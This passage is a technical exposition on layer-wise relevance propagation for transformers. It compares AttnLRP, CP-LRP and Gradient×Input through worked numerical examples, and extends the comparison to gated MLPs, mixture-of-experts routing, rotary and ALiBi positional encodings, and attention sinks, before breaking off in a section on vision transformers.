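AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, also assigns relevance to the queries and keys, which receive none under CP-LRP. It propagates relevance from the head's output to the attention weights, then through the softmax to the queries and keys. This requires one rule for products, used for both the weighted sum of the values and the query-key product, and another for the softmax. Linear layers, activations and normalisation keep the epsilon and identity rules described earlier.

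A head with two tokens and single-number vectors is enough to follow the calculation. Let the query be 1, the keys 2 and 0, and the values 3 and 1, with no scaling of the scores. The example is invented, and its arithmetic comes from none of the papers. (The figures below come from unrounded values, so the last digit of a sum can be off by one.) The attention scores are 2 and 0, the softmax turns them into weights of 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is

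$$O = 0.881\cdot 3 + 0.119\cdot 1 = 2.762 .$$

The output is also the quantity to explain, so it starts with a relevance of 2.762.

### Half for the weights, half for the values

Each entry of a head's output is a sum of products, $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}$, and AttnLRP treats the sum and the products separately. For the sum, it treats each product as a single number and uses the epsilon rule to divide the entry's relevance among the products in proportion to their values. In the example, the two products receive 2.642 and 0.119.

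The uniform rule then splits the relevance of each product equally among its factors. A weight takes part in one product for every entry of the value vector, while a value entry takes part in one product for every position that attends to it. Each therefore collects its halves over a different index:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp}),\qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp}) .$$

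Here $\varepsilon$ takes the sign of $O_{jp}$. The 2 in the denominator makes the relevance of all the weights and values add up to that of the output, apart from the small amount that $\varepsilon$ absorbs. Applying the epsilon rule to both factors without the 2 would double the total. In the example, the two weights get 1.321 and 0.060, and so do the two values. Each value gets half the relevance it gets under CP-LRP.

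Achtibat and colleagues give two arguments for equal shares. The first uses the linearisation recipe. In a product $ab$, each factor times its derivative is $ab$, so the two terms add up to $2ab$ and the bias term must be $-ab$. For $2\times 3$, the sum is $6 + 6 - 6$. Splitting the $-6$ evenly between the factors leaves 3 for each, and so does dropping it and rescaling the two terms to sum to 6. In a single product of $N$ factors, each factor likewise gets $1/N$ of the relevance, but treating the product as a chain of pairwise products gives different shares.

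The other argument uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the inputs that produced it. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the result, and averages these changes over all possible orders. If an absent factor counts as zero, the first factor of $2\times 3$ to be added leaves the product at 0, and the second raises it to 6. Each factor is second in half of the orders, so each gets 3.

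*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example of why halving is needed. An input of 3 is multiplied by weights of 4 and 5 to give a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but Gradient×Input assigns the input 360 because it counts the full effect through both the query and the key. Dividing by two gives the correct value. The example supports the total more than the equal split, since the query and key come from the same input, which would receive 180 however the total was divided between them. In attention, the query and key usually belong to different tokens, so the split determines how much credit each token gets.

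The Shapley argument also assumes that an absent factor has the value zero, which is an odd choice for an attention weight because a softmax never returns zero and scores of zero give equal weights. Suppose instead that an absent weight in the example counts as 0.5, and an absent value still counts as zero. Adding the first value before its weight raises the product from 0 to 1.5, and adding the weight then raises it to 2.642, a gain of 1.142. Adding the weight first changes nothing, so on average the first weight gets 0.571. The second weight gets −0.190, because it falls from 0.5 to 0.119. Together the weights now receive 0.381, about a seventh of the total, and the values receive 2.381, whereas each group received 1.381 before. The even division between content and attention therefore depends on comparing the head with one that attends to nothing, rather than one that attends equally to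 both tokens.

### The softmax and its bias term

Under the uniform rule, the two weights hold 1.381 of relevance, which the softmax has to pass to the scores. Achtibat and colleagues linearise it at the actual scores. For a single row with scores $S_i$ and weights $A_i$, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial S_i} = A_j\big([i=j] - A_i\big),$$

with $[i=j]$ as in the normalisation rule, so the linear form of each weight is

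$$A_j = \sum_i A_j\big([i=j] - A_i\big)\,S_i + \tilde b_j .$$

The general rule for linearised layers multiplies every term by $R(A_j)/A_j$. The factor $A_j$ cancels, so score $i$ receives $([i=j] - A_i)\,S_i\,R(A_j)$ from weight $j$. Adding this up over all the weights in the row gives the softmax rule:

$$R(S_i) = S_i\Big(R(A_i) - A_i\sum_j R(A_j)\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is positive when a weight has more relevance than its proportional share. In the example, the first weight has a relevance of 1.321, and its proportional share is $0.881\cdot 1.381 = 1.216$. Multiplying the difference of 0.105 by the score of 2 gives the first score a relevance of 0.210. The second score is zero, so its relevance is also zero. The remaining 1.171 stays in the bias terms $\tilde b_j$ and is not assigned to either token.

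Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by noting that a softmax whose inputs are all zero still outputs $1/N$ for each of the $N$ weights. They compare this constant to the bias of a linear layer, which also absorbs part of the relevance.

The comparison accounts for 1 of the 1.171. With scores of zero, the head would weight both tokens equally and output 2, and the uniform rule would assign half of that, 1, to the attention weights. This share corresponds to the constant part of the softmax. The other 0.171 is approximation error, because a linear approximation at the actual scores predicts weights of 0.671 and 0.329 at zero, where the true weights are both 0.5.

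*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) names the same two sources of error. It calls the first one structural bias and describes it as relevance that spreads evenly over the inputs when all the scores are equal. That description fits a rule that distributes the bias term over the scores, but the AttnLRP rule gives every score of zero a relevance of zero. The paper also says that the AttnLRP rules conserve relevance locally, which is true of the products but not of the softmax, where 1.381 enters in the example and 0.210 leaves. Arras and colleagues correctly describe the softmax step as Gradient×Input applied to one layer, and say that it does not conserve relevance.

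### Queries and keys

An attention score is again a sum of products, $S_{ji} = \sum_r Q_{jr}K_{ir}/\sqrt{d_k}$, so the two-part rule for the weighted sum applies a second time. You and colleagues write it out in full:

$$R(Q_{jr}) = \sum_i \frac{Q_{jr}K_{ir}/\sqrt{d_k}}{2\,S_{ji} + \varepsilon}\,R(S_{ji}),\qquad R(K_{ir}) = \sum_j \frac{Q_{jr}K_{ir}/\sqrt{d_k}}{2\,S_{ji} + \varepsilon}\,R(S_{ji}) .$$

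In the example, the query and the first key each get a relevance of 0.105. This relevance then passes through the linear layers that produced the queries and keys to reach the tokens, as the relevance of the values does.

Dividing by $S_{ji}$ gives a finite result even when large terms cancel to make the score zero, because the softmax rule has already multiplied by $S_{ji}$. In the previous section's example, the relevance of the terms 1.5 and −1.5 exploded under the identity rule. Here, neither the score nor its terms get any relevance.

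### Three answers for the same head

CP-LRP, AttnLRP and Gradient×Input give the following scores for the example:

| Recipient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 2.642 | 1.321 | 2.642 |
| Second value | 0.119 | 0.060 | 0.119 |
| Query | 0 | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| First key | 0 | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| Second key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of these | 2.762 | 1.591 | 3.602 |
| Absorbed at the softmax | none | 1.171 | not applicable |

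When the attention weights are held fixed, the CP-LRP column gives each token's exact contribution to the output. The first token contributed 2.642 and the second 0.119.

Gradient×Input measures sensitivity. Raising the query by 1 per cent raises the output by about 0.004, which is 1 per cent of the query's attribution of 0.420. Raising every number in the head by 1 per cent raises the output by about 0.036. These figures are correct as rates of change, but the attributions sum to 3.602, which exceeds the output of 2.762 by 0.840. This excess is twice the covariance between scores and values, which matches the formula of Ali and colleagues.

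In this head, AttnLRP equals Gradient×Input with a factor of one half for every product that relevance passes back through. Relevance for a value passes through one product, so it is half the value's Gradient×Input score. Relevance for the query or a key passes through two, so it is a quarter of the score. The query's relevance of 0.105 is positive because its match with the first key raised the output by directing attention to the token with the larger value. If the two values trade places, the output falls to 1.238 and the same match gives the query and the key a relevance of −0.105 each. CP-LRP cannot show that the way a head distributed its attention lowered the output. The size of the relevance is harder to interpret than its sign, since it depends on both the halving and the linearisation.

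The halving also changes the balance between paths through a model. Suppose a residual connection carries the number 5, and a head that attends to only one token adds another 5. The sum has a relevance of 10, and the epsilon rule sends 5 down each path. CP-LRP passes all of the head's 5 to the value. AttnLRP passes on only 2.5, and the other 2.5 disappears at the softmax, whose slope is zero when one weight is 1. Under AttnLRP, information that passes through three such heads in a row keeps an eighth of its relevance through the values, while information that stays on the residual path keeps all of it.

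### The dispute over strict conservation

Ali and colleagues want every layer and component to conserve relevance, partly so that the explanation doesn't give any attention head too much or too little weight. On this view, a linear layer that replaces a nonlinear one should have no bias term.

Achtibat and colleagues accept this for functions that return zero at zero, such as products and RMSNorm, but make an exception for the softmax because its output at zero is not zero. They also dispute that any relevance is lost, since they count the bias's share as part of the total.

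Their stronger argument concerns what happens when one forces the softmax to conserve relevance. There are three simple ways to do it while still sending relevance to the scores. For the weights in the example, which hold 1.381 in total, the results are:

| Treatment of the softmax | First score (2) | Second score (0) | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity rule | 1.321 | 0.060 | 0 |
| Linearise, spread the bias evenly | 0.795 | 0.585 | 0 |
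| Linearise, omit the bias | 1.381 | 0 | 0 |
| Linearise, let the bias keep its share (AttnLRP) | 0.210 | 0 | 1.171 |

The first two rows assign relevance to a score of zero. Achtibat and colleagues show that problems arise in general when a conserving rule assigns relevance to an input that is zero while the output is not. The next step backward then divides by that zero, which made the relevance explode in the test on LLaMA 2-7b. In the small head, the relevance vanishes at that step instead, because the second key is also zero.

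Omitting the bias term avoids that problem but can reverse signs. Raising the first score lowers the second weight, so the first score should receive a negative share of that weight's relevance. With the bias term, it receives −0.105. Without it, the rule divides by the sum of the linear terms instead of the weight. Both that sum and the first score's linear term are negative, so the score receives +0.060. If all the scores in a row are equal, the sum is zero and the division fails.

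The instability is a good reason to avoid the first two treatments, but not CP-LRP, which bypasses the softmax. Choosing between CP-LRP and AttnLRP therefore requires other criteria.

The case for AttnLRP is weak on consistency. Achtibat and colleagues reject linearising LayerNorm at its actual input because the bias term would absorb almost all the relevance, yet the softmax's bias absorbs 85 per cent in the small head. Testing whether a function returns zero at zero separates the two layers, but it only shows that a softmax has some constant part. How much relevance that part should take depends on where one linearises. Achtibat and colleagues chose zero as the reference point for LayerNorm. The same choice for the softmax would give the first score a relevance of 0.5 in the example, not 0.210. With a first key of 10, the score would receive 2.5, although the weights together would hold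 only 1.5. Neither reference point describes the whole curve well.

The objection that heads can count for too much or too little also still applies. In the example, the values, query and keys receive a total of 1.591, which is half the output plus half the covariance between scores and values. The covariance has a quarter of the weight it has in Gradient×Input, but it still affects the head's total, whereas under CP-LRP the total always equals the head's output. The covariance can also be negative. With the two values swapped, the scores receive −0.210 and the bias absorbs 0.829, more than the 0.619 that entered the softmax.

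An advantage of AttnLRP is that it gives nonzero scores to parts of the model that affect the output. Achtibat and colleagues also compare heatmaps for the question about the 1922 Everest expedition. AttnLRP highlighted the correct answer token most strongly, while CP-LRP put much of its relevance on the marker at the start of the text and highlighted apparently irrelevant words such as "attracts". The comparison covers a single passage and concerns how plausible the heatmaps look. Achtibat and colleagues note that the model attends to many tokens in the text, so an accurate attribution will highlight more than the answer. The heatmap also doesn't show that the start marker had no effect.

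### Adding a constant to the scores

Adding the same amount to every attention score in a row leaves the weights unchanged, but it changes the relevance under AttnLRP because the softmax rule multiplies by the scores themselves.

Adding 1 to both scores in the example makes them 3 and 1. The weights are still 0.881 and 0.119 and the output is still 2.762, but the relevance of the scores changes from (0.210, 0) to (0.315, −0.105). Subtracting 2 from the original scores makes them 0 and −2, and the relevance becomes (0, 0.210), which moves all of it to the second score. The total is 0.210 each time because the bracketed factors in the softmax rule are 0.105 and −0.105, so the changes from adding a constant to both scores cancel. Gradient×Input has the same defect, with changes twice as large, and CP-LRP avoids it by assigning the scores no relevance.

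A relevance of 0.210 for a single score therefore means little, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. The softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is 2 here, and that difference can't be attributed to either score alone.

Such shifts occur in real models. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) shows that a bias in the layer that computes the keys adds the same amount to every score in a row, so it does not change the softmax output. In the example, a key bias of 1 changes the keys to 3 and 1 and their relevance from 0.105 and 0 to 0.157 and −0.052.

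However, this bias does not change the relevance of the tokens or the query. One layer further back, the epsilon rule splits each key's relevance between the token and the bias. The first token contributed two thirds of its key, so it receives two thirds of 0.157, or 0.105. The second token contributed nothing to its key, so it receives zero. A key bias can therefore distort a ranking of attention scores or key neurons while leaving the token heatmap unchanged.

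The shift changes the tokens' relevance when it comes from their own vectors, because there is no bias to absorb the difference. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) notes that a constant direction in the embeddings can supply the same terms as a bias. If every token's vector contains such a component and it adds 1 to each key, the two tokens receive 0.157 and −0.052 through their keys. The second token then appears to have counted against the output, although the head's weights and output are the same as before.

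### Decisive and redundant matches

The softmax rule uses the slope of the softmax, so it can assign little relevance to an important score where the slope is close to zero. This happens when a head puts almost all its weight on one token. If the first key in the example is 10, the first weight is 0.99995 and the output is practically 3. The query and the key receive about 0.0002 each, compared with 0.105 when the key was 2. The stronger match receives less relevance, even though without it the head would attend to both tokens equally and the output would be 2.

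Achtibat and colleagues discuss this saturation mainly for the softmax at a model's final output, where it could stop the flow of relevance entirely. They suggest a higher temperature there, which means dividing the softmax inputs by a number above 1 to flatten the result, but they did not test this and always explained logits. They point out that the values inside attention still receive their half of the relevance. The explanation therefore does not vanish, but it becomes close to the one CP-LRP gives. The lookup of Ben's number from the previous section best shows the weakness of CP-LRP, but the softmax rule adds little there. A head that finds the right entry with near certainty would leave the two occurrences of "Ben" with almost no relevance through the query and the key.

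The other case involves tokens that carry the same information. Edin and colleagues rewrite the derivative of an output logit $z$ with respect to an attention score as

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial S_j} = A_j\sum_{k\neq j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k),\qquad g_k = \frac{\partial z}{\partial A_k} .$$

Each term compares the benefit of attending to token $j$ with the benefit of attending to token $k$. The sum is small if the other weights are small, as in the saturated head, or if every token with a sizeable weight has a similar benefit. Edin and colleagues prove a bound for the second case and call the effect attention self-repair. When one token's score drops, the softmax moves its weight to another token that supplies nearly the same value, so the output barely changes.

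Adding a copy of the first token to the example shows the size of the effect. The keys are now 2, 2 and 0, the values are 3, 3 and 1, and the output is 2.873. Each of the two matching scores receives a relevance of 0.059, compared with 0.210 for the single score before. Setting one of them to zero lowers the output by only 0.086, but setting both to zero lowers it by 0.540, more than three times the sum of the separate effects. A near-zero relevance for a query or key can therefore mean that the match had no influence, that it was overwhelmingly strong, or that another token could have replaced it.

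Edin and colleagues report that self-repair occurred for all the inputs and language models they examined. Their method keeps the halving at products and the constant denominator in normalisation, but changes the softmax step. During the backward pass, it recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which gives more weight to tokens that the head had nearly ignored. The values of these tokens are likely to differ from those of the favoured tokens, so the differences $g_j - g_k$ are no longer all zero and some relevance reaches the queries and keys. The forward pass and the model's output stay the same. They chose this change by experiment rather than deriving it from a propagation principle, looking for the modification that best approximated the effect of removing several scores at once.

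## Gated layers, expert routing and positional encodings

Current language models also multiply activations outside the attention formula. Their MLPs contain gates, some models weight the outputs of several MLPs, and many encode word order by rotating queries and keys. As with attention, an LRP rule for each of these products has to either split the relevance between the factors or treat one factor as a constant.

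### Gates in the MLP

The plain MLP has one linear layer before its nonlinearity. SwiGLU, which *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes as a standard component of modern transformers, has two and multiplies their outputs:

$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = \text{SiLU}(W_g x)\odot (W_u x),\qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

The factor with the SiLU is the gate, and the other factor is the signal. A final linear layer maps the product back to the token's vector.

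AttnLRP applies the uniform rule to the product of the gate and the signal, so each gets half of the product's relevance. The identity rule passes the gate's half through the SiLU, and the epsilon rule propagates both halves through the linear layers. Suppose the gate's input is 2 and the signal is 3. SiLU(2) is 1.762, so the product is 5.285. If the product's relevance is also 5.285, each factor gets 2.642. Gradient×Input assigns 5.285 to the signal and 6.545 to the gate, which together are more than twice the product.

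The alternative is to hold the gate constant and give the signal all 5.285. Ali and colleagues did not discuss gated MLPs, but Achtibat and colleagues extend CP-LRP to them in this way, by analogy with its attention rule. The extension shares that rule's drawback. Attention may have brought information from two tokens to this position, with the gate depending on one and the signal on the other. Changing the gate's input from 2 to −2 would lower the product from 5.285 to −0.715, yet the token that the gate depends on gets no relevance.

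For recurrent networks, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) justifies treating the gate as a constant by arguing that gates control the flow of information but are not information themselves. It also lists this rule as derivable from Deep Taylor Decomposition and the equal split as not derivable, but Achtibat and colleagues later derived the equal split in that framework.

The argument about control suits a sigmoid gate, which stays between 0 and 1. A SiLU has no upper limit and is close to $z$ for large positive $z$. In that range, the layer multiplies two nearly linear functions of the same vector, so calling one of them the gate is a weak reason to assign all the relevance to the other.

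The equal split is also easier to defend here than in attention. Its Shapley derivation treats an absent factor as zero, which is odd for an attention weight but natural for a gate, since SiLU(0) is 0. For the same reason, no bias term absorbs relevance, and both halves reach the token's vector in full if the linear layers have no biases. *MambaLRP* (2024) also assigns half to each factor and uses the identity rule for the SiLU, in a family of models without attention. Lee and Millan Arias conclude that rules should attach to elementary operations such as multiplication, so that new layers built from known operations need no new rules.

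### Routing to experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP with many, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A small linear layer, the router, scores the experts. The layer keeps the $k$ highest scores, turns them into weights with a softmax, and adds up the weighted outputs of the chosen experts $F_i$:

$$y = \sum_i A_i\,F_i(x),\qquad A = \text{softmax}\big(\text{TopK}(W_r x)\big).$$

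This has the same form as an attention head, and AttnLRP uses the same rules. If the two chosen experts have scores of 2 and 0 and outputs of 3 and 1, relevance is divided as in the small attention head of the previous section, and the softmax's bias term again absorbs 1.171 of the total relevance of 2.762. The relevance of the first score then passes through the router to the token's vector. If the routing weights were treated as constants, as in the extended CP-LRP, all the relevance would go to the experts and none to the router.

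The router and the experts read the same token's vector, so the split of relevance between them affects which entries of that vector receive relevance, not which token does. As in attention, the split also reduces the layer's share of relevance relative to the residual connection.

The rules explain the weights of the chosen experts but not why those experts were chosen. An expert that narrowly missed selection gets no relevance, although a slightly higher score would have put it in place of a chosen expert. With $k = 1$, the only weight is always 1. The softmax rule then assigns no relevance to the score and absorbs half the relevance, even though the router selected the only expert used.

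Results also depend on which experts the softmax covers. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) notes that it may run over all the experts instead of only the chosen ones. In that case, an unselected expert with a positive score can receive negative relevance because its score lowered the other experts' weights.

Integrated Gradients has more trouble with expert selection, since the router can choose different experts at different points along the path from the baseline. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the output on 60 questions. The gap stayed large and unstable when the model recomputed its selection along the path, and holding the selection constant removed most of the gap. LRP avoids the problem because it explains a single forward pass, in which the selection has already been made.

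### The component ablation

Achtibat and colleagues tested how much each rule contributes. They started with CP-LRP everywhere, including constant gates and constant routing weights, and switched one type of layer at a time to AttnLRP.

For LLaMA 2-7b, the score is the area between two curves that track the model's output as tokens are removed, one starting with the least relevant tokens and the other with the most relevant. A larger area means a more faithful ranking. For the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7b and the encoder-decoder model Flan-T5-XL, the score is how often the most relevant token lies inside the annotated answer to a question. The number in brackets measures the overlap between all positive relevance and that answer.

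| Rules | LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP in all layers | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.90 (0.83) |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 (0.53) | 0.94 (0.84) |
| … and in gated MLPs | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 (0.57) | – |
| … and in routing | – | – | 0.96 (0.72) | – |

On LLaMA 2-7b, the gate rule helped about as much as the attention rule. It added 0.41 on the film reviews and 1.44 on Wikipedia text, where the attention rule had added 0.37 and 1.64. These gains are several times the standard errors in the paper's main results, about 0.05 and 0.13. Part of the difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP on a Llama model therefore comes from their gate rules.

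The evidence on routing is weaker. The last step raised Mixtral's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.96, but this accuracy is agreement with an annotated answer, which measures plausibility, and the ablation does not test faithfulness for this model. That step also makes two changes at once, because AttnLRP sends relevance through the router and shrinks the experts' share. A variant that halved the experts' share but sent nothing to the router would have separated the two effects.

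Achtibat and colleagues conclude that AttnLRP's advantage grows with the number of nonlinearities in the model. However, they tested the three models on different tasks with different measures, and Flan-T5-XL, which they describe as having neither gated layers nor routing, started at 0.90 and had little room to improve.

Other work supports a split between the two factors, but not always an equal one. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) varied how credit was divided between content (values and signals) and control (queries, keys and gates) on a set of factual prompts. Token scores were most faithful when content received 50 to 70 per cent of the credit, but scores for individual heads and neurons were best when it received about 20 per cent.

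### Relevance assigned to position

Attention on its own treats the tokens as an unordered set, so transformers need a positional encoding to represent word order. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier LRP methods lose the relevance that belongs to this encoding. Their method, PA-LRP, builds on AttnLRP.

The argument is simplest for learned encodings, where the model adds a trained position vector $p_i$ to the token embedding $e_i$ before the first block. The sum is an ordinary addition, so the epsilon rule gives the position vector

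$$R(p_i) = \frac{p_i}{e_i + p_i + \varepsilon}\,R(e_i + p_i),$$

computed entry by entry. If an entry of the embedding is 3, the position adds 1, and the sum has relevance 8, then the embedding gets 6 and the position 2. Scoring only the embedding loses the 2. In three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, Bakish and colleagues found that position held 16.75, 22.39 and 9.22 per cent of the total relevance (Tiny, Small and Base). The same rule covers sinusoidal encodings, which add fixed sine and cosine values instead of learned ones.

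This loss is easy to avoid. The 6 and the 2 belong to the same token and add up to 8, the relevance of the combined vector before the split. Reading the scores at the combined vector therefore conserves relevance without a new rule.

The Llama models use rotary encodings, which rotate pairs of entries in each query and key in every layer instead of adding anything to the embeddings. The angle is proportional to the token's position, so the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. AttnLRP treats the rotation as a constant, whereas Bakish and colleagues give it relevance by redefining the input as token-position pairs. Each token then has its embedding and, for each layer, a separate positional part that holds the entries of the rotation matrix.

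PA-LRP treats the rotated query as a product of two inputs, the rotation matrix and the original query, and applies the rule for matrix products. Half the relevance goes to the rotation, and the same happens for the key. The final score of token $i$ adds up positive relevance only:

$$R_i = \sum_d R(e_{i,d})^+ + \sum_k\sum_{d} R(p_{i,k,d})^+ ,$$

where $k$ runs over the layers, $d$ over the entries, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero.

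### A rotary example

Take a key (0, 1) at position 0 and a query (2, 1) at position 1, and let one step rotate a vector by an angle with cosine 0.6 and sine 0.8. (The example is invented.) The key stays as it is. The query becomes

$$(0.6\cdot 2 - 0.8\cdot 1,\;\; 0.8\cdot 2 + 0.6\cdot 1) = (0.4,\; 2.2),$$

and the attention score, without scaling, is 2.2. Without the rotation it would have been 1.

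If the score has a relevance of 4.4, the uniform rule gives 2.2 each to the rotated query and the key. All of the query's share goes to its second entry, because the first is multiplied by a zero in the key. The second entry is the sum of two products, 1.6 and 0.6, and each receives relevance equal to its value. AttnLRP passes both amounts to the original query, which ends up with 2.2. PA-LRP splits each amount again, so the query and the rotation end up with 1.1 each.

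The key's share also splits into 1.1 and 1.1, although its rotation matrix at position 0 is the identity. The rotation always gets half, regardless of how much it affected the score, even when a token attends to itself and the two rotations cancel. Before the filter for positive values, a token's positional score is therefore half the relevance of its rotated queries and keys, summed over the layers. It shows how much the token took part in directing attention, but does not isolate the effect of its position.

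Bakish and colleagues also give a rule for ALiBi, which adds a term proportional to the distance $i - j$ to the attention score. They treat the distance as the sum of $i$ and $-j$ and apply the epsilon rule. For neighbouring tokens at positions 2 and 1, the positions receive 2 and −1 times the relevance of the distance. At positions 1,000 and 999, they receive 1,000 and −999 times that relevance, though the distance is still 1. The published formula omits the minus sign. In a long context, such scores would mostly reflect how far into the text the tokens are. The experiments do not include a model that uses ALiBi.

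### Where the gain comes from

The language tests follow the scheme of Ali and colleagues. AUAC is the area under the activation curve, where higher is better, and AU-MSE is the area under a curve of squared error, where lower is better. Each cell gives AttnLRP, the positional relevance alone, and full PA-LRP, in that order:

| Model and task | Generation AUAC ↑ | Generation AU-MSE ↓ | Pruning AUAC ↑ | Pruning AU-MSE ↓ |
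|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, IMDB | 0.779 / 0.771 / 0.796 | 7.63 / 6.79 / 6.52 | 0.777 / 0.771 / 0.790 | 6.55 / 6.82 / 6.33 |
| Same, quantised | 0.774 / 0.758 / 0.785 | 11.35 / 10.73 / 10.14 | 0.767 / 0.758 / 0.778 | 10.07 / 10.77 / 9.69 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, IMDB | 0.803 / 0.788 / 0.806 | 8.07 / 3.92 / 4.92 | 0.792 / 0.788 / 0.805 | 4.03 / 3.95 / 4.08 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple choice | 0.365 / 0.374 / 0.377 | 66.40 / 61.01 / 61.29 | 0.354 / 0.364 / 0.368 | 68.86 / 63.14 / 63.42 |
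| LLaMA 3-8B, next token | 0.559 / 0.557 / 0.562 | 41.70 / 40.54 / 40.47 | 0.559 / 0.556 / 0.561 | 42.00 / 40.80 / 40.74 |

PA-LRP beats AttnLRP in 19 of the 20 comparisons, usually by a small margin and without error bars. The exception is the pruning error on Tiny-LLaMA, although Bakish and colleagues claim better scores on all metrics. They also report a 51.41 per cent improvement in generation error for that model, but that figure is for the positional scores alone, and full PA-LRP improved the error by 39 per cent.

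Lost relevance cannot explain these gains, because all the language models here use rotary encodings. A fixed rotation is a linear map, so AttnLRP passes all of its relevance on to the query and key. The proof that PA-LRP conserves relevance in such models starts from the assumption that the ordinary token scores already sum to the output. Adding positional relevance to those scores would make the sum exceed the output, unless the relevance of the query and key were reduced by the same amount. The filter for positive values breaks conservation in any case.

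Bakish and colleagues also construct a small ALiBi head in which existing rules assign zero to every token, and argue that the rules are therefore unfaithful. But all tokens in the example have the same value vector, and the formula leaves out the softmax. With a softmax, the weights sum to one and the head gives the same output whatever the order of the tokens, so zero is correct.

An ablation on LLaMA 2-7B suggests that PA-LRP's gains depend on how it combines the scores. Without the separate positional parts and their positive-only sum, its generation AUAC fell from 0.796 to 0.759 and its pruning AUAC from 0.790 to 0.758, both below AttnLRP. The pruning error rose to 7.16, also worse than AttnLRP, and only the generation error, at 7.12, remained better. There is no control that collects AttnLRP's own query and key relevance in every layer and filters it in the same way, without reference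 to position. Since the positional scores alone often match AttnLRP, that relevance seems to carry a useful signal.

For DeiT, which has learned encodings, the conservation argument does apply, but the results on ImageNet photographs are mixed. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, PA-LRP raised the area under the accuracy curve for the predicted class from 52.2 to 55.0 for the Base model, from 50.7 to 53.5 for Small and from 43.8 to 50.1 for Tiny. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, where lower is better, PA-LRP did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons. On Tiny, for example, the area rose from 2.8 to 3.6. The heatmaps' overlap with object outlines, which measures only plausibility, rose slightly, from 50.1 to 51.4 per cent (Base), 50.0 to 51.7 (Small) and 52.9 to 55.9 (Tiny).

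The filter affects these results too. If an embedding entry of 3 and a position entry of −2 add up to 1 with relevance 1, the shares are 3 and −2, and PA-LRP keeps only the 3. The vision experiments do not compare PA-LRP with the plain relevance of the combined vector, a comparison that would have tested conservation by itself.

### Shared keys and attention sinks

Llama 3 models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Arras and colleagues had to adapt ALTI-Logit, a related method with its own custom forward pass, to handle this. LRP needs no new rule, because the relevance of a shared key or value is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the heads that use it.

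Attention sinks, which are tokens that attract much attention but contribute little content, make the scores harder to interpret. The usual sink is the marker at the start of the text. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

Suppose a sink has a score of 2.2 and a value of 0, and another token has a score of 0 and a value of 5. The attention weights are about 0.9 and 0.1, so the output is 0.5. CP-LRP assigns relevance of 0.5 to the other token's value and none to the sink. AttnLRP assigns 0.25 to the other token's value and −0.49 to the sink's score, because the sink drew attention away from the only token with a nonzero value. Half of that −0.49 goes to the sink's key, which therefore receives about −0.25, equal in magnitude to the relevance of the value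 that supplied the whole output. Subtracting 2.2 from both scores would move the −0.49 to the other token's score without changing the output.

Researchers may leave out the start marker. *ADAG* (2026), a system for describing how components of a model influence each other, found that most of the attribution for MLP neurons in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct went to this marker. The paper suggests attention sinks as the likely cause and excludes the marker from its input profiles. This is reasonable when comparing the words of a prompt, since the marker comes before all of them and its vectors are the same for every prompt. But the remaining scores no longer add up to the explained output, so a conservation check has to include the marker.

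## Vision transformers and the noise problem

A vision transformer (ViT) is a transformer whose tokens are pieces of an image. ViT-B-16, a standard model for sorting photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 square patches and uses a linear layer to turn each into a vector. It also adds a class token and computes the logits from that token's final vector. The blocks have plain MLPs and LayerNorm, so CP-LRP and AttnLRP need no new rules for attention. But the heatmaps are full of speckle when the linear layers use the epsilon rule. Removing the speckle improved the scores far more than any change to the attention rules.

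### From patches to pixels

In a language model, LRP stops after adding up the relevance of a token's embedding entries, because a token has no smaller parts. An image patch consists of 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, and the first layer computes the patch's vector from weighted sums of these 768 numbers. Applying a linear rule once more divides the patch's relevance among the numbers, and adding up the relevance of each pixel's three colour values gives a score for that pixel.

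Attention rollout gives one score per patch of 16 × 16 pixels, and the enlarged map looks like a checkerboard. Achtibat and colleagues show this pattern for rollout, for its gradient-weighted version and for AtMan, a method that suppresses attention to one token at a time and records how the output changes. They attribute the pattern to low resolution, but they also see a checkerboard in almost every other method, including some that score pixels directly. In those cases the first layer is a likelier cause, since it applies the same weights to every patch and any pattern in the weights repeats every 16 pixels.

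### Gradient shattering

The speckle is a separate problem. Achtibat and colleagues, citing a 2017 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues, attribute it to gradient shattering, in which a deep network's gradient can change abruptly between two nearly identical inputs.

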